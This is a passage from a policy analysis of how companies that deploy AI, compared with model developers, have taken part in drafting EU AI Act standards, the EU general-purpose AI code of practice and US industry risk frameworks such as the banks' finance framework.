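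The lunch at Évian is the best example of influence in the other direction, from the guest list to the discussion. Its official theme was AI deployment, so the guests could have been hospital and factory managers. The French hosts invited developers instead, and the best-documented result was a discussion of standards for the developers' own models. Different guests might have steered the discussion towards deployment, but this isn't certain, because the suspension of Anthropic's models had just alarmed every government that relied on them and the idea of a standards body was already circulating. In April, a contributor to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, had proposed one modelled on FINRA.

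Participation has a clearer effect on details once the theme is fixed. If 李's account is right, Zuckerberg and Huang helped to stop an executive order that would have put the new standards body under federal oversight, and the three companies behind the plan went ahead without the order. All five companies were developers or chip makers with direct access to the White House. Their disagreement changed who would supervise the standards, but none of them disputed that the standards were about the most advanced models.

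## How committee membership shapes the text of the European AI standards

Members of a standards committee write the rules, so a company should lose more by being absent there than at a summit. EN 18286, the standard on quality management, is the only AI Act standard to have gone through the whole procedure, from the Commission's first request in May 2023 to citation in October 2026. A bank on the committee, JTC 21, might have changed the wording at a few points during that time. But the EU's legislators and the Commission had decided what the standards would cover, and for whom, before the committee finished any of the texts.

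### From the request to the first draft

The Commission starts the procedure by requesting standards on particular subjects. The current request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), replaced the one from 2023 and lists ten subjects. Before adopting it, the Commission consulted the European standards bodies, the European AI Board, on which national governments sit, and the EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. A large bank or hospital group had no formal place in that consultation, although it could lobby its government. This is the worst stage to miss, because JTC 21 can't add a subject to the request on its own. CEN and CENELEC may tell the Commission that the scope needs adjusting, but a deployer that wanted a change would first have to persuade them.

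JTC 21 then turns the subjects into work items, which are projects with a title and a scope, and an editor manages the text of each. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and set the starting point for everyone else. Other drafts start from existing text. More than a third of the standards on JTC 21's 2024 overview closely resembled ISO/IEC texts.

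A bank that joins after the first draft can still propose changes, but it has to argue against existing wording instead of offering its own procedure for reviewing loan scores as the starting point. Some groups would still welcome the help. In December 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported that the draft standard on datasets needed more contributions. That standard may affect whether a software firm has to test its loan-screening system on farm workers, and a bank with ten years of repayment records could have contributed to it.

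### Comments, enquiry and vote

In June 2025 the committee put the drafts on quality management and risk management to an internal ballot. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, ETUC's AI task force met on 13 June, agreed on a set of comments and sent them to the working group, which went through everyone's comments in a series of meetings. Companies absent from those meetings couldn't defend their proposals. By December the risk management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft and was still clarifying which organisations the standard applies to, a question that clearly matters to deployers.

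A company that missed the earlier stages can still comment in the public enquiry, though its national deadline may fall before the European one. Two changes announced at JTC 21's November 2025 meeting make late objections harder to accommodate. The Commission will assess each requested standard before its enquiry begins, and the committee's new calendar sets strict time limits for dealing with comments.

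The scope of EN 18286 changed after the enquiry draft. The draft applied to organisations that provide AI systems, and the final scope, which StandICT.eu reproduces, adds an emphasis on high-risk systems. Outsiders can't tell who asked for the addition.

The national standards bodies then vote on the finished text. A bank can urge its national mirror committee to vote against it, but one country out of 34 will rarely defeat a standard. CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026 (*First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, CEN-CENELEC, 2026).

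### What the Commission can still correct

The European Commission follows the drafting closely. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act's implementation. The observers explain the law and comment on drafts but don't write them. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

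A deployer could complain to these officials, but the complaint would succeed only if the text failed to meet the law or the request. The Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content of a text that meets both. If a clause is lawful but expensive for hospitals, the Commission cannot rewrite it.

Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, the remedies are narrower still. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object that the standard doesn't fully satisfy the legal requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A bank can't formally object itself. The Commission could also replace a deficient standard with "common specifications", though it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so.

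### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the international committee SC 42's standard on managing AI, in December 2023, before the AI Act became law in 2024. Its editor was Marta Janczarski of Microsoft, who was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. An expert active on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the standard as the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. This would have suited companies that already followed ISO/IEC 42001, since they would have had little more to do.

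JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, thought ISO/IEC 42001 fitted badly with the AI Act, because the standard deals with an organisation and its processes while the Act deals with products. The two also define risk differently. ISO management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, and the Commission read ISO/IEC 42001 as concerned with risk to the organisation. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

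The risk to a firm can differ greatly from the risk to the people its system assesses. Suppose the loan-screening system wrongly marks down 1,000 farm workers a year, and correcting it would cost the software firm €300,000. If the firm expects to lose only €100,000 from complaints and cancelled contracts, the error is a tolerable risk to the firm. But the Act requires it to consider whether the harm to the 1,000 applicants is acceptable, which the firm's expected losses don't measure.

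The expert on both committees said that the international definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". This criticism is slightly overstated, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems may affect individuals and society. But the standard leaves them more freedom to weigh those effects against their own aims.

Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that in May 2024 the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the AI Act, indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act. JTC 21's members eventually agreed to write a separate standard by going through the international one line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from it where necessary. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the argument delayed the start of this work by more than a year.

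Some of its interviewees suspected that large technology companies welcomed the delay because they preferred to keep the work at the international level. Nobody has produced evidence that the companies intended to cause a delay, and those that believed they could get ISO/IEC 42001 accepted had enough reason to keep arguing for it without wanting one.

The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), was a compromise. It follows the Act on the meaning of risk, but it takes one clause on record-keeping unchanged from ISO/IEC 42001 and adapts others on leadership, policy, objectives and the reporting of concerns. ISO/IEC 42001 went to its own European enquiry, from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026, for adoption alongside EN 18286. Adoption would make it a European standard, but without the legal benefit of a harmonised one.

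The published accounts mention no deployers on either side of this dispute. Deployers had a stake in it because the draft defines "quality" as compliance with regulatory requirements. The draft includes a note that this differs from ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, which includes customers' expectations. A loan-screening system with a confusing settings page and slow support could therefore fully meet the draft's definition of quality. A dozen banks on the committee might have objected to this narrow definition, but it would probably have survived because Article 17 is about compliance.

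### What each standard asks of a company that only buys AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. A bank that only buys its loan-screening system can adopt a policy under it, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check its suppliers and audit the results. An outside auditor can certify all this. The certificate might reassure customers or a supervisor, but it creates no presumption that the bank meets its duties under the AI Act.

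EN 18286 places no direct requirements on the bank. Almost all the requirements in the enquiry draft begin with "the provider shall", so they apply to the software firm. The approved text may differ in places, but it still covers organisations that provide AI systems.

The draft still affects the bank, mainly through the instructions for use. It requires the software firm to write these clearly for its intended deployers, who may have no technical background, and to explain installation, maintenance and use. If the firm can't monitor the system without the bank's help, for instance because it runs on the bank's own servers, the instructions must include any monitoring requirements necessary to reduce risk. The firm must also consider specifying technical checks, recommending tools and advising on the skills the bank's staff need.

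Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions, so a software firm that applies this clause can create work that the bank is legally required to do. A bank in the working group might have asked for a limit, such as requiring the firm to build the monitoring tools into the product where it reasonably can. The absence of deployers more plausibly made a difference to this clause than to any other in the draft.

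Other clauses help the bank. The firm must set up procedures for deployers to report serious incidents to it and to suspend use of the system. It must inform deployers, where relevant, if the system or the firm's quality management falls short of the requirements. It must also consider how its system interacts with other AI systems, which would help the hospital whose ward alarm depends on another vendor's risk scores.

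The draft's provisions on support and system changes are weaker. The clause on support services for deployers uses "should", which marks a recommendation in a standard, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. A provider that plans changes to its system in advance may describe them in the instructions. If it does, it should also say how users will learn of changes it has made, but the clause does not require notice beforehand. A separate clause requires the provider to give interested parties updated technical documentation when a system's characteristics change. A note lists examples of these parties, including authorities and the provider's own staff, but not deployers, possibly because the documentation is meant to prove compliance to auditors and authorities.

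A bank that builds its own loan-screening system has to meet the whole standard. It must evaluate and monitor its suppliers and keep whatever they supply under the control of its quality management system. This is reasonable when the supplier is a firm that labels training data, but difficult when it is a large model developer whose contract the bank can barely negotiate. The draft recommends that providers ask suppliers to disclose vulnerabilities, but it places no duty on the suppliers.

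### The ten subjects and the deployer's duties

The Commission's request covers Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, although the Commission left out Article 9, on risk management, in its reply to the Ombudsman. The ten subjects are risk management, datasets, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Several are close to the deployer's duties in Article 26, but each covers only what the provider does.

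| Deployer's duty under Article 26 | Nearest subject in the request | What the subject leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Information for deployers | How a deployer puts the instructions into practice |
| Have competent people oversee the system | Human oversight | Training, staffing and time per case |
| Use suitable input data | Datasets used to build AI systems | The data that the deployer feeds in |
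| Monitor the system and suspend use when a risk appears | Quality management, including providers' monitoring after sale | The deployer's own monitoring |
| Keep the logs it controls | Logging capabilities | How the deployer stores and uses the logs |
| Tell people that a system plays a part in decisions about them | None | The whole duty |

The standard on human oversight can require that a bank's loan officer be able to see and reverse a score, but it won't specify how many applications one officer can sensibly review in a day.

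JTC 21 also works on documents outside the ten subjects, and some of these could help deployers. ETUC lists a project on assessing the impact of AI on fundamental rights. The Act requires this assessment of some deployers, including those that score individuals' credit. The planned standard on bias, which supports the one on datasets, covers bias unwanted by either the provider or the deployer. So the committee has not ignored deployers, but a document outside the request can't give them a presumption of conformity.

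### Standards for single sectors

The Commission's request allows the standards to cover particular sectors but doesn't require it. They "may provide specifications" for specific sectors, depending on a system's purpose and context. For accuracy, the Commission does ask for measures specific to certain systems where these are justified. The request also refers to sector requirements for human oversight in a later section, but that section contains none. They may have been dropped when the Commission revised the 2023 request.

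JTC 21 could therefore have written a part on credit scoring, for example on how to measure a score's accuracy when nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. The specialised projects that ETUC described in December 2025 mostly covered types of task, such as processing language or images. Organising projects by task suits technology companies that sell the same product to many industries. It would also suit a committee with little time, and JTC 21 couldn't finish even the general standards by the deadline. A few banks willing to do the drafting might have got a credit-scoring project started. That possibility is a better argument for banks to attend than the gap on Article 26, because the request let the committee choose whether to cover credit scoring.

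### Other explanations for the focus on providers

Deployers' absence from JTC 21 can't explain why no standard supports Article 26. The presumption of conformity for high-risk AI applies to requirements on the systems, so the Commission requested standards for those requirements. Deployers could have lobbied for a different law, but it isn't clear that they would have wanted one. A standard on how deployers oversee AI systems might have set a minimum time for reviewing each loan file, and most banks would rather decide that themselves.

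The Commission also has a checklist for assessing standards, and one criterion is that requirements should concern product design and properties, "not set to an economic operator and its competence or resources". Taken literally, this would exclude a clause on training loan officers. But the enquiry draft of EN 18286 has whole clauses on the provider's resources and the competence of its staff, and the Commission still cited the finished standard. The Commission evidently doesn't apply the criterion when the Act itself regulates an organisation, as Article 17 does. Article 26 also regulates organisations, so the checklist alone wouldn't have ruled out a standard for deployers if the Commission had requested one.

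The comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 also counts against blaming JTC 21's membership for the omission of deployers from EN 18286. Insiders say technology companies dominate SC 42 even more than they do JTC 21, yet SC 42's standard covers deployers. The most likely reason is that SC 42 could write for any organisation that might adopt its standard, while JTC 21 had to support a particular article of the Act.

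The international standard is probably more useful than the European one to a bank that wants a framework for its own use of AI. But deployers didn't necessarily write it, and following it may still be expensive for them. Technology companies may like a standard that encourages their customers to take responsibility for how they use a product. The international standard is less suited to the bank's loan applicants, who gain more from the European definition of risk.

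Membership seems to have had more effect within these limits. The enquiry draft includes an annex on consulting people whom a system may affect, and a worked example in which a company developing a system to recruit or manage workers should consult them and their representatives. ETUC had commented four months earlier, and the consumer organisation ANEC had contributed from the beginning. Neither can be shown to have written these passages, and the Commission had told CEN and CENELEC in its request to bring in expertise on fundamental rights. Still, a trade union presence is a natural explanation for the example about workers' representatives. The draft is less detailed on consulting deployers, and only requires providers to consider whether to involve them.

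### The delay and the postponed duties

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 explains only part of the delay in the European standards. It delayed EN 18286 by more than a year, yet that standard was still the first to be finished. At JTC 21's November 2025 meeting, Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. Experts from banks and hospitals might have reduced that shortage, especially on datasets and oversight, but more members would also have meant more comments to resolve.

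The EU's legislators responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, but the final law sets new dates instead. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June (European Parliament and Council, 2026). The law entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

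The postponement covers deployers as well as providers, so banks that never sent anyone to JTC 21 also gained sixteen months. But loan applicants must wait longer for the Act's protection, and banks must wait to learn what information their software suppliers will have to give them.

The other requested standards were still in development in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. The most detailed public account of them is from ETUC in December 2025. ETUC expected the drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight to go to public enquiry in January 2026, and those on accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment in February. At that time, the risk management draft was nearly complete, and the drafts on datasets and bias were at an earlier stage. The cybersecurity group was rewriting its draft after the Commission found that it didn't yet meet the conditions for a harmonised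 standard.

The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it. A new request would give deployers another chance to ask for standards on their own duties. To influence the standards still being drafted, a bank can join its national mirror committee now or wait for the next public enquiry.

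## How much say companies that build on AI models had in the EU code of practice

JTC 21's standards are for high-risk systems. A separate code of practice spells out the EU's rules for the general-purpose models inside many of those systems, and companies could help draft the code much more easily than they can join JTC 21. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model providers, downstream providers (firms that build their own systems on a model), other industry organisations, civil society, rightsholders and academics. It didn't name deployers, although a bank could presumably have applied as one of the "other industry organisations". Meetings were online, and the drafting took less than a year. But model providers also had meetings with the drafters that other participants could not attend.

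### How the drafting worked

Thirteen experts wrote the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered the most serious risks of the most capable models. Other participants could comment on drafts but not write them, whereas a company's expert on JTC 21 can help write a standard.

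Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024). A public consultation before the first draft drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first and second drafts drew 354 and 336.

The model providers held their first workshop with the chairs on 23 October 2024, before the first draft came out in November. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* described the draft as based on the consultation and on that workshop. The working groups, which were open to everyone else, discussed the draft the week after it came out.

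*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that participants in those larger meetings submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat. Of the nearly 400 organisations that the AI Office had approved, slightly more than 30 were on the reported list for the provider workshops. Sources said that the others were promised the minutes of those workshops but never received them.

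### Who took part and what they asked for

Nobody seems to have published a count of the downstream providers or deployers that took part. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists downstream providers among those at the opening meeting but doesn't give a number. CEPIC (2024), an association of picture agencies, reported that 32% of respondents to the consultation were from industry, 25% were rightsholders, 16% were from civil society and 13% were from academia. "Industry" could include a firm that sells a loan-screening system, the bank that buys it, and OpenAI. At least half of the respondents were start-ups or organisations with fewer than 49 employees. Small organisations are evidently willing to answer a survey, which requires far less of them than a seat on a standards committee.

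Participants also had trouble finding each other. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up later. A software firm looking for others with the same complaint about model documentation would have had the same trouble.

Organisations that spoke for downstream firms published some of their requests. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, pointed out in its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) that downstream providers and deployers must comply with the high-risk rules on matters such as data, oversight and accuracy. Many of these requirements are technical, and a firm can often meet them only if the model is suitable. ALLAI therefore wanted the code to match the high-risk rules more closely.

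The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a non-profit in Munich, works with start-ups, small firms and public institutions, which it expected to make up most of the EU's downstream providers. These organisations depend on largely foreign model developers and have little bargaining power. In *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers*, the institute welcomed the third draft's standard form for documenting a model because it would make models easier to compare, but complained that downstream providers would not see the parts on model architecture, data management and energy use. If the reason was trade secrets or security, it wanted the chairs to say so publicly.

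Not every association with downstream members wanted stricter rules. SIIA (2024), an American trade association for software and information companies, has nearly 400 members, including developers and deployers of AI. It favoured transparency but cautioned against rigid requirements that might expose trade secrets. Some deployers may therefore have belonged to an association that argued for less disclosure than they needed.

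### Documentation from the first draft to the final code

Article 53 of the AI Act requires model providers to give downstream providers enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum information required, and the Act protects trade secrets. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that lawmakers added general-purpose AI to the Act late in the legislative process and left these provisions relatively vague, so the code's chairs had a lot to decide.

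The table follows five items through the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It shows what model providers would routinely give downstream providers. "Authorities only" means that regulators could request the item but downstream providers would not receive it. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their total is a rough measure of its size.

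| Item | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the model suits | Part of a general description | A list of types of high-risk system | Not specifically |
| Number of parameters | Exact number | Exact number | A range |
| Share of training data from each source | Yes | Authorities only | No |
| Main characteristics of the training data | Yes | General description | Authorities only |
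| How the developer processed the data | Yes | General description | General description |

The firm that sells the loan-screening system could manage with a range for the number of parameters. Losing the characteristics of the training data matters more, because they include the regions and languages the data covers, which could help the firm work out why a model misreads applications from one part of the country.

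The change on high-risk uses probably matters most. Under the second draft, a developer would have listed any types of high-risk system that its model could be part of, and the software firm could have checked the list for credit scoring before building anything. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which Microsoft's German subsidiary sent to Germany's economy ministry in February 2025, argued that such a list risked confusing downstream providers and disrupting innovation. The third draft, published in March, dropped the list and let developers describe either the kinds of system their model suits or the kinds it doesn't. The final code kept this choice. A developer can now write "decision support systems" without making clear to the software firm whether that includes loan decisions.

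Microsoft's paper doesn't prove that Microsoft caused the change. Other developers may have made the same request, and the Act mentions only the "type and nature" of systems, not high-risk ones specifically. A developer also can't test a model for every high-risk use, so it might have left suitable uses off the list out of caution. Still, Microsoft was claiming to know what would confuse its customers, while ALLAI had asked for a closer link to the high-risk rules.

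The appliedAI Institute got part of what it wanted. The final form gives downstream providers a description of how the developer processed the data and a general description of the model's architecture, though the recommended length for the latter is 20 words. Figures on energy use still go only to authorities.

Developers' critics won at least one argument. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the chairs to stop requiring figures on the computation needed to run a model. The code's final documentation form still requires them, though only authorities can ask to see them.

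### Answers within 14 days

Downstream providers' main gain was a new right to request information. In the third draft, signatories promised to provide additional information that downstream providers needed "in a timely manner". The final code requires signatories to provide it within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. Signatories must also publish contact details for such requests, which should help a software firm that uses the model through a cloud company and has no contract with the developer.

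The final code also made the limits on this right clearer. The right covers only information needed to understand the model or comply with the Act, and the developer may protect its trade secrets. The third draft had mentioned only confidentiality safeguards, which mainly concern what recipients do with the information. In Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a software industry association welcomed the final code's protection of trade secrets.

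Suppose the software firm wants to know how well the model interprets seasonal income. The standard form has no field for test results, so the firm has to ask the developer. The developer might reply within 14 days that it has never tested this, and the code's transparency chapter would not require it to run the test. The chapter requires developers to update their documentation when they release a new version, but not to warn downstream providers beforehand.

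### What reaches the bank

A bank that only buys the finished system has no right to any of this information. The bank depends on what the software firm includes in the instructions for use. The firm also has to keep the developer's confidential information secret, so it may be unable to show the bank the completed form. Publishing the documentation would solve this problem, and the code encourages developers to consider it but doesn't require it. A bank that builds its own tool on a model is a downstream provider and can ask the developer for the information directly.

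Deployers could also provide information about models. ALLAI proposed a formal channel for people outside the developers to report changes in a model's behaviour, and a bank would be well placed to use one. Microsoft suggested in its paper that developers could receive and investigate reports from deployers instead of monitoring the systems built on their models. The final transparency chapter requires a contact point for the AI Office and for downstream providers, but not for deployers.

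### Signatures and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign. A firm that builds on either company's models can't rely on the 14-day promise, although Article 53 still applies. The code's documentation duties don't cover many free and open-source models, but they do cover the most capable ones.

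None of the 21 signatories is a bank, hospital group or manufacturer, which is unsurprising because the code is only for companies that provide models. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator, is the closest to a deployer, but it presumably signed as a model provider. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. Downstream providers have no obvious place on it, so they could have less say over how developers interpret the code than they had over its wording.

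The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office could enforce them a year later for new models and will be able to from August 2027 for models that were already on the market. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give developers a reason to answer downstream providers' questions. There seem to be no public figures on requests, refusals or late answers, so it is unclear how often developers answer.

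### Whether equal access would have changed the code

According to Desmarais, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. Civil society had one workshop, after the third draft, and one participant recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible. The timeline on the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists workshops for model providers but none for downstream providers. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission again gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

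Consultants supporting the AI Office also reviewed or summarised participants' written comments, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources. Downstream firms had to rely on summaries more than developers did, because developers could speak to the chairs directly. The lead consultancy, Wavestone, was a Microsoft partner. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the two groups planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest. Such ties don't show that anyone distorted a summary.

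During the drafting, the European Commission explained the separate workshops by describing model providers as the "main addressees" of the code. Google complained that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders", which was true by headcount. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society.

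The Commission's explanation is a good reason to ask developers privately whether a safety test is feasible, but a poor reason to hear only from developers in private meetings about documentation. The code sets out what developers owe to downstream providers, and those providers know best which information they are missing.

A workshop for downstream providers would have given them a better hearing but little more bargaining power, so it might still not have saved the list of high-risk uses. Developers could threaten not to sign the code, and it would have achieved little without their signatures. Meta's chief lobbyist made that threat early in 2025, and Meta later refused to sign. A small software firm has no comparable threat, because it can hardly stop using every leading model.

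Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk for developers to consider, and the third draft of the code made it one. The appliedAI Institute objected strongly to the lower priority for fundamental rights. If developers do less testing for discrimination, more of it falls to companies that build on their models, such as one that sells a loan-screening system.

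Downstream participants probably still gained something by taking part. Developers had little reason to propose a 14-day deadline for themselves, so the idea may well have come from downstream participants, though the chairs or the AI Office could also have proposed it. Deployers gained less, and better access for downstream providers would not necessarily have helped deployers. Neither ALLAI nor the appliedAI Institute asked for model documentation to go to the companies that buy the finished product.

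## AI bodies in which deploying companies do take part

On 19 November 2026, seven large American companies launched America's AI Deployer Council to demand more say in AI policy. The members are FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, John Deere, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer and United Airlines, according to Mills (2026), in *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*. All seven count as deploying companies, since none mainly sells AI or information technology. Some also build AI into their products. John Deere, for example, sells sprayers that use cameras and AI to tell weeds from crops. For those machines, its position is like that of Philips with its scanners, and the farmers are the deployers.

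The council worries about sudden shutdowns as well as incident reports that never reach customers. Its adviser, John Bailey, told Mills that if a developer abruptly withdraws a model for safety reasons, businesses that depend on it for essential work could face new dangers. For example, an airline that uses a model to help rebook passengers could lose it during a storm. The council also hopes to persuade a sceptical public of AI's benefits, which has little to do with safety.

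Mills quotes no reply from developers or officials, but the article came out on the day of the launch. The deadlines set at the White House two weeks later covered only the goals already in the developers' September accord.

The council's complaint that corporate America has been left out of AI policy is only partly right. FedEx and Pfizer already had seats on the AI for Good Global Commission, and banks had written an AI risk framework with American regulators. The complaint is much more accurate about rules for the most capable models. Six companies signed the September accord (Nolan, 2026, *AI's biggest players promise to police themselves at the White House*), and all six build AI or the chips for it.

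Software companies had made a similar complaint a year earlier. In June 2025, Axios (2025) reported the launch of an AI Integrators Council for companies that build AI into their products. Its members were Alteryx, Atlassian, Box, Docusign, Peraton, SAIC, Salesforce and Twilio. None of them is a deploying company in the sense used here, and most resemble the software firm that sells the loan-screening system. Like deployers, they want better information from model developers, but they don't share deployers' interest in what software firms owe their customers.

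### JPMorgan's wider coalition

JPMorgan had begun organising other users of AI before the council existed. In July 2026 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, started calling the heads of large banks and technology firms to invite them into a coalition on AI risk. *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026) attributes this to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. By early August the effort had drawn more than 40 companies from banking, energy, utilities, telecoms and transport. It grew out of the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which JPMorgan had helped set up with Mastercard and Berkshire Hathaway Energy.

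The coalition is meant to give its members a shared understanding of how companies deploy AI, what risks this creates and which safeguards they need. It also plans to coordinate with federal regulators. Cyberattacks on water systems in Minnesota and other states have made the work more urgent. In a separate project, banks are testing the most capable models for security weaknesses.

Few companies have enough at stake to do this much organising. JPMorgan has nearly 1,000 AI uses in operation, in areas such as fraud prevention and document review, and Bank of America has approved more than 300. A single rule on monitoring or supplier information could affect hundreds of systems at a bank of this kind, so these banks have good reason to act without waiting for smaller companies to contribute.

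Neither the coalition nor the council seems to have published detailed standards. The two bodies show that some large deployers want to take part, but not what rules those companies would write.

### A framework by banks and their regulators

Executives of financial institutions worked with federal and state regulators in the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group to fill gaps in how the industry uses AI, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*. The group was a partnership between a committee of American financial regulators and the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body. The Treasury described the aim as "practical implementation rather than prescriptive requirements".

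According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), more than 100 financial organisations worked on the institute's risk framework, from community banks and credit unions to multinational banks and insurers. KPMG also describes the role of NIST, the US standards agency, as pivotal. KPMG contributed to the framework and sells services for applying it, so its praise is weak evidence of the framework's quality, but the paper describes the contents in detail.

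The group produced six sets of documents. The Treasury published the framework and a glossary of AI terms on 19 February 2026, and the other four followed by 26 March, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026). The American Bankers Association (ABA), which publishes the journal, co-wrote two of those four, on AI-assisted fraud and on attacks against identity checks. PNC, a large bank whose chief executive was a member of the oversight group, co-wrote the paper on data quality. It proposes a "nutrition label" for data, which could show the buyer of a loan-screening system how few farm workers its test data included. The last paper covers explaining the outputs of generative AI.

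The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, offers the framework for free. A bank first answers a questionnaire on topics including how much AI affects its business, whether it uses other companies' AI and how sensitive its data is. The answers place the bank in one of four stages of AI adoption. The stage determines how many of the framework's 230 control objectives apply, from 21 at the first to all 230 at the fourth. Each objective describes a policy, process or step for reducing a risk, such as updating the bank's AI policies when the law changes. For each objective, a reference guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence that the controls work.

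The stages depend more on how a bank uses AI than on its size. KPMG describes a bank at the third stage as not yet using AI for critical business decisions, so a small bank that lets a purchased system decide on loans would seem to belong in the fourth stage and face the whole list. That makes sense for loan applicants, but a bank with two compliance officers would struggle to complete the list.

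The framework creates no legal obligations, but the law firm ZwillGen expects it to become an important reference in examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026). An examiner who has seen one bank follow the framework may well ask the next bank why it doesn't.

NIST has begun related work for other industries. In April 2026 it started to adapt its general AI framework for critical infrastructure (Watson, 2026, *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*). NIST also took comments until 6 October on a draft framework for testing and evaluating AI systems. The infrastructure project should give power companies and water utilities a chance to take part, like the one banks had.

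### The banks' framework and the developers' promises

The finance framework keeps the functions, categories and subcategories of NIST's general 2023 AI Risk Management Framework and adds the 230 control objectives beneath them. The table compares the finance framework's main provisions on four points with two sets of promises by developers, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the September 2026 accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the accord's official title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

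| Point | Finance framework | Developers' promises |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in the place of use | Banks measure a system's performance under conditions like those of actual use | Developers consider the context of deployment when they assess a model's risks |
| Supplier documentation | Banks document and monitor the risks of suppliers' software, data and models | Developers publish a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses |
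| Monitoring after launch | Banks monitor systems in use and plan for overrides, appeals, incidents and changes | Developers monitor their models' capabilities and how close they come to risk thresholds |
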